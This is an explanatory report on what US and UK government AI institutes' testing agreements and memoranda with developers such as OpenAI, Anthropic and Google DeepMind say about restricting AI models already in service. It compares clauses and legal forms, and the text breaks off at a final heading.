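# What government AI institutes' agreements with developers say about restricting AI models already in service

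## What are these agreements, and who has signed them?

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, for abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, they might test whether a model can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. American developers deal most with two institutes, one in the US Commerce Department and one in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Neither can license a model or take one off the market, so they depend on agreements with developers. Since 2024, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements that let the institutes test models before release and often after it.

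Testing before release has had most of the attention, but problems with a model can also emerge once the public is using it. By then, other businesses have built on the model, and withdrawing it would disrupt them. This problem became real in June 2026, when the US government forced two Anthropic models out of service. The testing agreements are an obvious place to look for a quicker or less disruptive way to handle such cases, because they already connect the government's technical staff with the developers'.

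### The two institutes and what they test

The US body, called "the US institute" here, has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute after its 2023 executive order on AI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its main role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Presumably as a result, the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super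 Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The institute's tasks have barely changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats almost word for word the one in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* from June 2025, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The institute is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

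The institute's position is less secure than its steady list of tasks suggests. It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. As of May 2026, Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would give the institute permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

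The British institute, UK AISI, also dates from 2023 and has about eight times the American institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. It is a directorate of DSIT, so it answers to a minister. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The institute has tested how well models persuade people and how well they hack. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, a result that drew interest from other governments, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

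The UK and US AI safety institutes both grew out of an agreement made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. There, firms including OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted a voluntary scheme under which such institutes could test new models before release, The Press and Journal reported. The two governments signed a memorandum in 2024 to develop tests together, according to the US Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In an early case, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

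Companies have several reasons to share unreleased models with governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told FedScoop that working with the US institute strengthened the company's ability to find and reduce risks. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that rigorous testing builds trust in AI systems. UK AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that governments learn about the risks and developers get help strengthening their systems.

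Politics probably matters too, though companies mention it less in their announcements. In May 2025, Lutnick presented the US institute as a place to have a model checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But a year later, one day before Google, Microsoft and xAI signed, the Trump administration was reported to be considering a mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware. A voluntary agreement looks attractive next to a mandatory review. How much that prospect influenced any of the three companies is guesswork, since such agreements take more than a day to draft.

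### Who has signed, and when

On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US institute's memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which give it access to major new models before and after release. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* notes that US authorities did not disclose what the renegotiation changed.

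Meta was not taking part in May, when Tom's Hardware wrote that every major US developer was. Seven weeks later, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the last holdout among the major American developers and reported that the administration was pressing it to join. Meta hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

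In Britain, DSIT has published memoranda with four developers. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Next came the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian company, followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). All four are broad statements about public services, research and investment, with a part on security. UK AISI also signed its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it announced in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

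| Developer | Government party | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | US institute | August 29, 2024 (since renegotiated) | NIST |
| Anthropic | DSIT | Signed February 13, 2025 | DSIT |
| Cohere | DSIT | Published June 16, 2025 | DSIT |
| OpenAI | DSIT | Published July 21, 2025 | DSIT |
| Google DeepMind | DSIT | Published December 11, 2025 | DSIT |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | US institute | May 5, 2026 | NIST |
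| Microsoft | UK AISI | Announced May 5, 2026 | Microsoft |

The dates in the British rows don't show when testing began. UK AISI had worked with Google DeepMind for two years before the December 2025 memorandum, and it tested an Anthropic model eight months before Anthropic signed. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both refer to an existing partnership with UK AISI. So UK AISI's access to models presumably rests on other arrangements, which Reuters calls "agreements", and the published memoranda are an incomplete guide to what a developer has promised its testers.

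### What the legal form changes

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do. It usually has no legal force, and all four British ones state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. A developer that stopped giving access would break its word and strain its relations with the government, but no court would make it resume. Nor would a court enforce the government's side. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months and creates no financial commitments. All four also allow for binding agreements alongside them, such as a confidentiality agreement covering a particular test.

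A cooperative research and development agreement is a type of US agreement that dates from the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. It lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint research with an outside partner. The agreement binds both sides and typically sets out who owns the results and what each side must keep secret. Either side can usually leave on notice, so the agreement protects continued access less well than it protects information.

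A contract is an exchange of promises that a court can enforce. Governments mostly use contracts to buy things, and they can include conditions on the service they receive. The developer must meet those conditions for that customer, but they don't by themselves require it to change what it offers everyone else.

NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding. In 2026 it referred only to "agreements", which doesn't establish their legal form. The word "voluntary" on its website doesn't either, because people also enter binding contracts voluntarily. The legal form determines only whether a court could enforce a promise. Even a binding agreement wouldn't require a developer to withdraw a released model unless it had a clause requiring that.

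### How a model in service differs from one under test

During a test, a few government staff use a copy of the model provided by the developer. Often the developer has reduced or removed the copy's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. No business depends on that copy. If the results are alarming and the model is still unreleased, the developer can delay the release, which mostly affects the developer itself.

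A model in service runs on the developer's servers and often on those of cloud companies that resell it, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models. Customers have built it into their own software, and some have contracts that promise it will be available. A restriction therefore affects people who had no part in the testing and may learn of it only when something stops working. If the model is resold, the restriction also has to be applied to the reseller's service.

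Tests with and without safeguards also provide different evidence. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do if every protection failed. Finding out whether a member of the public can get the same help requires attacking the version in service to look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards. A government that wanted to restrict a released model would need both kinds of evidence.

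Because the developer controls access to a hosted model, it can restrict the model without switching it off. It can limit the model to certain accounts, as OpenAI planned with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cyber defense model that Mediafax described as meant for a small group of institutional users. It can disable a feature, such as code execution, or tighten the filter on one subject. It can also limit a model by region. UK AISI wrote in a letter published in September 2026 that no organization outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Withdrawing the model for everyone is the broadest restriction and by far the most disruptive for customers.

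None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026. Open models also limit what restricting a hosted model can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, restricting a hosted model because of its hacking ability delays wide access to similar ability by months. That delay could still be very useful to people patching software.

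### Requests and orders

A restriction request is a government's request, without legal force, that a developer limit, change or withdraw a model in service. A restriction order has the same aim but is legally binding. The June 2026 action against Anthropic was an order. A company can refuse a request, negotiate, or comply only in part, but defying an order exposes it to penalties. An order also needs a legal basis that a judge can examine, while a government can make a request informally, such as by phone.

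The institutes' voluntary agreements give them no power over a developer's products, so they can only ask a developer to restrict a model. Their scientists' findings can lead to an order only if another part of government has the authority to issue one and decides to use it.

Government requests to developers are already fairly common. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That request concerned testers' access, so it was not a restriction request in the sense above, but it was made in the same informal way. British ministers never confirmed any general loss of access. In October, according to The Indian Express, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

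In practice a request can be hard to refuse, because the US government buys AI services and can stop buying them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware, and other developers will have drawn lessons from that. It may also be unclear who is making the request. In October CNA carried a report that three senior officials of the US institute would move to the White House, and a developer that hears from one of them may struggle to tell whether the request is based on a technical finding or a political preference.

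Despite this pressure, the legal difference between a request and an order remains. A company that gives in to a request has usually made its own decision, and it must justify that decision to its customers with no ruling to appeal. If it receives an order, it can at least show the order to its customers and challenge it in court.

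## What do the US agreements say about models already in service?

Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published any of the US agreements. Public information about them comes from two NIST announcements, a set of NIST slides and a few remarks by spokespeople. These make clear that the institute can test a model after release and that developers decide whether to change their products. NIST mentions no right to demand a restriction, no deadline for responding to such a demand and no procedure for lifting a restriction.

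That omission is only weak evidence about the agreements. If NIST announces that they cover testing after release, they almost certainly do, but an announcement leaves out most of what a document contains. Officials also had a reason not to publicize an emergency clause, since Lutnick had promised that the institute would not regulate. On the other hand, a research partnership agreement would be an odd place for such a clause.

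### What the public can see

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an account of the May 2026 signings, notes that the administration did not disclose any details of the agreements or what controls it might impose on a model after a bad test result.

The developers have been no more specific. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark on testing models "before widespread deployment". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told her he hoped the work would offer a framework that other countries could build on. Microsoft says its 2026 agreements with the US and UK institutes include work to test its models, assess safeguards and help reduce risks to national security and public safety. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, came closer to the subject of released models when she said that testing helps the company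 stay ahead of risks that emerge after deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But that is also a reason to test before release, and it leaves unclear what Microsoft would do if an institute found a problem afterward.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, has so far produced only related material. *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024) shows that NIST sent documents in an interim response to a request about its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that do research with the institute. Feathers made the request in April 2024, four months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements. A request for the agreements themselves might succeed in part. The act allows agencies to withhold confidential business information, which could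 plausibly cover how a developer provides an unreleased model. It's harder to see why that exemption would cover a clause naming the official who may call the developer in an emergency.

On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. As MeriTalk describes the letter, they did not ask for the text of the testing agreements. That month, Congress also began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

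### The August 2024 announcement

NIST wrote that under each memorandum the institute would receive access to a company's "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". The institute could therefore keep studying a model after customers have it, with the developer continuing to provide access. Since anyone can open an account to use a released model, this promise is useful only if the institute gets more access than an ordinary customer.

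NIST didn't say how long the access would last. It could be as long as the model is on sale or only a few weeks of tests. NIST also didn't explain whether "major new models" includes updated ones, or who decides. Developers often update a model in service without renaming it, and an update can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

Access to a model is also different from access to information about its users. With a copy of the model, the institute's staff can find a jailbreak, but they would need the developer's records to learn whether anyone has used it, and for what. An official deciding whether to ask for a restriction would want to know this, and NIST didn't mention any promise to share such records. Weeks after the signing, Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* questioned how much information the companies would share, and noted that a comparable arrangement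 with the British institute had produced mixed results.

The memoranda also cover joint research on how to evaluate risks and on "methods to mitigate those risks". This allows the institute's scientists to work on safeguards with the developer, which is expected to provide engineers' time and some technical openness. If the researchers design a better filter for questions about dangerous viruses, their research is complete once they have shown that it works. The developer still decides whether and when to put the filter into the product.

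NIST then said that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on "potential safety improvements to their models", in collaboration with the British institute. This may not be a term of the memoranda, because NIST presented it separately, as the institute's own plan. The institute could tell a developer what it thinks should change, but the developer could read the feedback and do nothing without breaking any promise in the announcement.

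Even so, the institute could use feedback to request a restriction. If testers found a released model using its code tool to break into hospital networks, the institute could ask the developer to switch the tool off until it had fixed the problem. That request would be feedback on a potential safety improvement, so the developer could hardly complain that the institute had overstepped. But there would be no agreed deadline for the developer's answer and no agreed standard of proof for the institute to meet.

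### The March 2026 slides

The fullest official summary of the memoranda is a table row in NIST's (2026) slides for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The row lists three things the institute gets from a memorandum: "privileged access to models pre and post deployment", confidential sharing of evaluation results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service.

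The waiver matters most for a model in service. A developer's terms usually forbid customers to attack its safeguards, and it can close the account of anyone who tries. NIST says the waiver allows testers to "jailbreak and probe for security issues". They can therefore attack the version the public uses, and the developer is supposed to leave them alone. It is less clear whether the waiver applies when another company resells the model. Amazon, for example, has its own terms, and a waiver from Anthropic wouldn't obviously cover an Anthropic model that Amazon hosts.

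Confidential sharing lets the institute give a developer a working attack without giving it to criminals. NIST says this sharing is meant to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods. Tightening a filter would fit that purpose well, but withdrawing a model would fit it poorly. NIST doesn't specify whom the confidentiality binds. If it binds the institute, officials might need the developer's consent before they could warn a reseller or tell customers why a model had changed.

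The same row gives the partners as "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The entry could mean that three developers had signed by March 2026, although NIST had announced agreements with only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also mean that NIST counted the developers as one group, alongside the British institute and the GSA.

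### The May 2026 announcement

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under a subheading about "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". Further down, it says its agreements with developers enable evaluation before release "as well as post-deployment assessment". They let the institute test a model in service, and they ask the developer to cooperate. NIST doesn't describe any step after an assessment reaches a finding, or say how many of the institute's more than 40 evaluations took place after release.

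The agreements also "support information-sharing", though NIST doesn't specify who shares what. This could mean that the institute sends its test results to the developer, as the March slides describe, or that the developer tells the institute about misuse it has seen. The second would be much more useful in deciding whether to restrict a model, but the phrase doesn't show that a developer must report anything.

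The wording that bears most directly on restrictions is "driving voluntary product improvements". A product is what customers use, so this clearly covers models in service. "Driving" suggests that the institute may press for a change, and "voluntary" leaves the decision with the developer. This has worked for security flaws, with NIST (2025) reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of the institute's research and testing. But the companies presumably wanted to fix those flaws anyway. Asking a company to switch off something customers pay for is a much harder request, and hardly anyone would call it a product improvement.

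NIST adds that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets the institute test a model's underlying abilities, but the developer has to prepare and hand over a more dangerous version. Because NIST says "frequently" and not "always", the agreements may leave the choice to the developer each time.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This allows government staff to run a model on secure systems and test it against secret information, such as details of a weakness in military software. Most of the developer's employees can't enter these environments, so if the government later requested a restriction because of a classified result, the developer might have to act on a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Some companies employ people with security clearances who could look at the evidence, but their colleagues and customers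 would still have to take their word for it.

NIST's announcement ends by saying the agreements have "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". The phrase refers to progress in AI, so it means the agreements won't go out of date with the next model. It could easily be misread as a duty to act quickly when a released model proves dangerous. A similar misreading may be why *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS, the institute's interagency group, as designed for rapid response. NIST doesn't describe it that way.

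### Who else sees the results

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings specialists from other agencies into the testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on November 20, 2024, less than three months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The US institute chairs the taskforce, whose founding members included the Defense Department with its National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in areas ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

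By May 2026 the taskforce included participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. The March slides list only the institute and five other members. Either several agencies joined in the spring or NIST counts the bodies inside a department separately.

The May announcement means that people from outside the institute may help evaluate developers' models. According to the March slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". A finding could therefore reach an agency that buys the developer's products or has legal powers that the institute lacks. NIST doesn't explain how this sharing fits with the confidential handling of results. NIST gives the taskforce no part in deciding what to do about a released model.

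This could be awkward for a company in dispute with one of the members. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was on NIST's list of members in late March 2026, the month it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is not public whether Pentagon staff saw results from tests of Anthropic's models. A developer in that position might well wonder whether anything it told the institute frankly would stay within the institute.

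Because so many agencies are involved, a developer also needs to know which one speaks for the government. NIST says that Lutnick designated the institute as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, collaborative research and best practice. A request to restrict a product doesn't clearly fall under any of these. Another agency with a worrying finding could go through the institute or contact the company directly, and NIST hasn't announced which it should do.

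### What the renegotiation changed

NIST says the 2024 agreements were renegotiated partly to reflect *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, so the talks probably took place between then and the May 2026 announcement. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This indicates that the two renegotiated documents are still memoranda, a form that Jackson described in 2024 as not legally binding. The form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is unconfirmed.

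The changed terms remain secret, but the two announcements differ in their wording:

| Subject | NIST, August 2024 | NIST, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Access "following" release | "Post-deployment assessment" |
| Changes to a model | Feedback on "potential safety improvements" | "Voluntary product improvements" |
| Main concern | Capabilities and "safety risks" | National security and international competition |
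| Other testers | Collaboration with the British institute | Evaluators from other US agencies |
| Reduced safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers provide such models "frequently" |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |

Some of these differences probably come from the administration's choice of words. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention the British institute, for example, but the institute took part in the work with OpenAI and Anthropic that NIST described in September 2025, and the March slides list it as a partner of the US institute. Testers may also have used models with reduced safeguards under the original memoranda. The table is better evidence of what each administration wanted to emphasize than of how the agreements changed.

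The Action Plan directs the institute to lead national security assessments of AI models and tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The instruction to regulators could mean that test results have consequences for a product. If the updated memoranda reflect it, they might allow the institute to pass results to a regulator, which would be a significant change for the developers, but there is no report that they do. Lutnick's promise not to regulate also makes a new power to restrict models unlikely.

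Changes of staff may have mattered as much as changes of text, because the effect of a memorandum that no court will enforce depends heavily on what the people involved understood it to mean. Chris Fall, the institute's director at the time of the May announcement, had just replaced a researcher who lost the job within days, and Associated Press reports that Fall resigned after a few months. His successors would find it difficult to honor, or even to know about, any informal understanding he had with a developer about handling a problem after release.

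### The nearest public text

The template agreement that NIST published for its AI Safety Institute Consortium is the closest public document to the developers' agreements. It is a cooperative research and development agreement, a binding type of research contract, with clauses on termination, confidentiality, liability and endorsement.

These are the usual concerns of research partners, and such clauses do little for a customer of a released model. A termination clause lets a partner leave the joint work but does not affect whether a product stays on sale. A liability clause normally settles which partner bears a loss, and a business that loses access to a model is not a partner. An endorsement clause typically stops a company from presenting work with a federal laboratory as government approval of its product. Confidentiality has the most bearing on restrictions. The federal law on these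 agreements forbids a laboratory to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner. An institute under such a rule could tell the developer what it had found but would have to be careful about what it told others.

The developers' agreements are separate documents, and their terms may be quite different. NIST's March slides list the memoranda with developers and the research agreements in separate rows. The research agreements give the institute things such as private benchmarks (sets of test questions) and data on how AI is spreading. More than 290 organizations have signed through the consortium. Membership implies little about testing. Jackson listed Meta among the consortium's members in 2024, and two years later the administration was still pressing the company to let the institute review its models.

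The template may also be out of date. On May 29, 2026, the government invited new members to join the group, now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. New members must still sign a cooperative research and development agreement, but NIST won't set the requirements for classified or national security work until after the launch.

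The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, another NIST document, shows how an agreement can limit the use of test results. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the institute, runs ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a research program that evaluates AI systems submitted by outside companies. In the agreement, the parties state that the program will not test systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". A company that signed this could object if an official later cited an ARIA score as grounds for restricting its product. It matters whether the developers' agreements with the institute have a similar sentence, but only the parties know.

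## What do the UK memoranda and other governments' agreements say?

The British government publishes its memoranda with developers in full. The five discussed here contain no clause on restricting a model already in service, and neither does a memorandum Australia signed with Anthropic. UK AISI's separate testing arrangements might contain such a clause, but the public knows little more about those than about the American agreements.

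### The British memoranda

OpenAI (2025) announced its memorandum as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth", and Anthropic said its own was meant to improve public services. The security commitments vary considerably.

Anthropic's memorandum mentions UK AISI in one bullet point, under which DSIT and the company will continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and "work together to mitigate these risks". That wording isn't limited to unreleased models, so it could cover fixing a model that customers already use. It doesn't specify who would propose the fix, what evidence they would need or how soon Anthropic should respond.

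The memorandum also refers to Anthropic's Economic Index, which provides data on how people use Anthropic's models. The data concerns models in service, but its stated purpose is to help the government understand the economy. The memorandum doesn't mention data on misuse.

Cohere committed to less. Its work with the government on AI security "may include exploring research collaborations" with UK AISI, on subjects such as safeguards and the risks of more capable models. DSIT doesn't list any model access for the institute. Researchers on two government fellowship programs do get access to Cohere's latest models, for use in their own projects.

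The "technical information exchange" section of OpenAI's memorandum says the company and UK AISI may develop a "new technical information sharing programme". This would be a natural place to report a jailbreak or a case of misuse after release, but DSIT doesn't specify what either side would share. The section also mentions developing "safeguards that protect the public". Such safeguards would have to be on models the public can use, but OpenAI doesn't promise to install any that result.

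It's also unclear how much the OpenAI memorandum has led to. Seven months after the signing, the government confirmed that DSIT had run no trials under it, in response to a freedom of information request from the consultancy Valliance (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026). "Trials" probably meant trying out OpenAI's products in public services, not UK AISI's tests.

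The Google DeepMind memorandum is the most specific. The company agrees to "enhanced technical information exchange" with UK AISI on what its most advanced models can do and on their "real-world impacts", including emerging security risks. Models mostly have real-world impacts once people are using them, so this exchange should cover released models. But the commitment is broad enough that a quarterly briefing on economic trends would satisfy it.

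The Google DeepMind memorandum is also the only one of the five in which a developer promises UK AISI access to its models, in this case "priority technical access to its frontier models". DSIT doesn't define "priority" or say whether the access continues after release. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models of the moment, so an older model that millions of people still use might not count. Google DeepMind also agrees to explore ways to "identify and remediate threats at scale", but this is about defending the country's computer systems, not fixing Google's own models.

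A more recent British memorandum is with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), published on June 8, the company will continue the research partnership it began with UK AISI in February. They are studying whether people can detect AI-generated voices and how a conversational agent's characteristics affect the way users see it. The memorandum leaves it to ElevenLabs to decide whether to change anything in response to the findings, even if the studies show that hardly anyone can tell a synthetic voice from a real one.

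### Australia and Canada

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, signed on April 1, 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), resembles its British one. The security part provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions, including Australia's own AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. It doesn't mention testing access, safeguards or released models.

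The Australian institute could not do much testing at that point. Nearly two months later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described it as "currently being established". Under the agreement outlined in that overview, Australia and the UK aim to share information about emerging capabilities and risks and about good practice in testing. If UK AISI found a problem in a model that Australians were using, this agreement would be one way for Australian officials to hear of it. They would then have to decide for themselves whether to contact the developer.

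Australia's memorandum with Anthropic doesn't give the company preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. It allows the parties to set up separate arrangements on specific subjects, which could include testing. Anthropic also states its commitment to upholding Australian law, which already applies to it.

Canada's published arrangements are with Toronto-based Cohere. Two ministers signed a memorandum with the company on August 19, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum is mainly meant to bring Cohere's tools into the public service and isn't binding, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Canada had also agreed a partnership with Cohere on AI research and safety in June, when the UK and Canada each signed a memorandum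 with the company, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

### The clauses side by side

The table compares the five British memoranda and the Australian one. None of the six has legal force, and none has a clause on keeping test results confidential, on reviewing the arrangement or on how either side can leave it early.

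| Parties | Role of the AI institute | Information to share | Closest wording on released models | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Anthropic | Continued research with UK AISI | Data on economic use of AI | "Work together to mitigate these risks" | Not stated |
| DSIT and Cohere | Possible research with UK AISI | Good practice in defense | "Safe and secure deployment of AI" | Not stated |
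| DSIT and OpenAI | Possible expansion of the UK AISI partnership | Possible new program with UK AISI | "Safeguards that protect the public" | Not stated |
| DSIT and Google DeepMind | Joint research, "priority technical access" | Capabilities, impacts and security risks | "Real-world impacts" | 36 months |
| UK government and ElevenLabs | Continued research on AI voices | Expertise on accessible services | None | Not stated |
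| Australian Government and Anthropic | Technical exchanges | Data on economic use of AI | None | Not stated |

Several of these gaps matter less than they seem to. A party that isn't legally bound doesn't need a termination clause, because it can stop at any time. Google DeepMind's memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should lapse around the end of 2028, but either side could lose interest long before then. Its data protection clause requires a separate agreement before the parties process personal data, which would matter if the company wanted to share records of what particular users had done with a model.

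The lack of a response time in all six documents matters more. Two parties can agree on one without making it binding, and a developer that had agreed to answer within a day would be embarrassed to take a month.

All five UK memoranda include wording meant to keep them from affecting future purchasing decisions. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT adds that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts. This wording protects companies whether or not they sign, but it doesn't clearly protect one that signs and later refuses a request to restrict a model.

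The British government also depends on some of these companies. By March 2026, Anthropic was developing an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice, according to a minister's answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If UK AISI found a serious flaw in a model that one of these services used, withdrawing the model would disrupt the government's own work, so officials would have good reason to ask for a narrower fix.

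### UK AISI's own arrangements with developers

The minister's answer also supports the view that UK AISI does its testing under other arrangements. Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had signed the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "to support industry cooperation", and he described UK AISI's research with the same companies separately.

Google DeepMind's agreement with the institute is the clearest. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced the company's memorandum on "foundational security and safety research" on the day that DSIT published its own. The company will share "proprietary models, data and ideas" with the institute, and the two will publish joint reports. They plan to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people emotionally and how it might change the labor market. None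 of these projects appears in the DSIT text, so the two memoranda are probably separate documents. Isaac and Larter present the research as an addition to the institute's earlier testing. Any terms for that testing may therefore be in a third document, or in no formal document.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists only the subjects of their agreement. Besides the work on testing and safeguards that Microsoft announced, the two will study how conversational AI systems interact with users "in sensitive contexts". That research could easily involve a chatbot that people already use, but the announcement doesn't cover what Microsoft would do if the chatbot was found to be giving harmful answers to people in distress.

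There is firmer evidence that UK AISI tests released models. In a written answer of October 28, 2025, Narayan said that the institute "evaluates models both pre and post deployment" in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, says that the institute assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations, and that its findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". It doesn't mention changes after deployment, perhaps because they are rarer or because fixing a problem before release sounds better.

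The institute's confidentiality terms aren't public, but the government's reluctance to discuss testing gives some idea of them. In January 2026, Narayan answered a question about whether UK AISI had received the same early access to recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is therefore unlikely to announce that it has asked a developer to restrict a model, and it could already have made such requests without the public knowing.

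These arrangements also depend on the US government, which isn't a party to them. Asked about British access after the White House's reported request to withhold new models, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. The US government could presumably also object if a British institute asked an American company to restrict a product.

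### What UK AISI says about its powers

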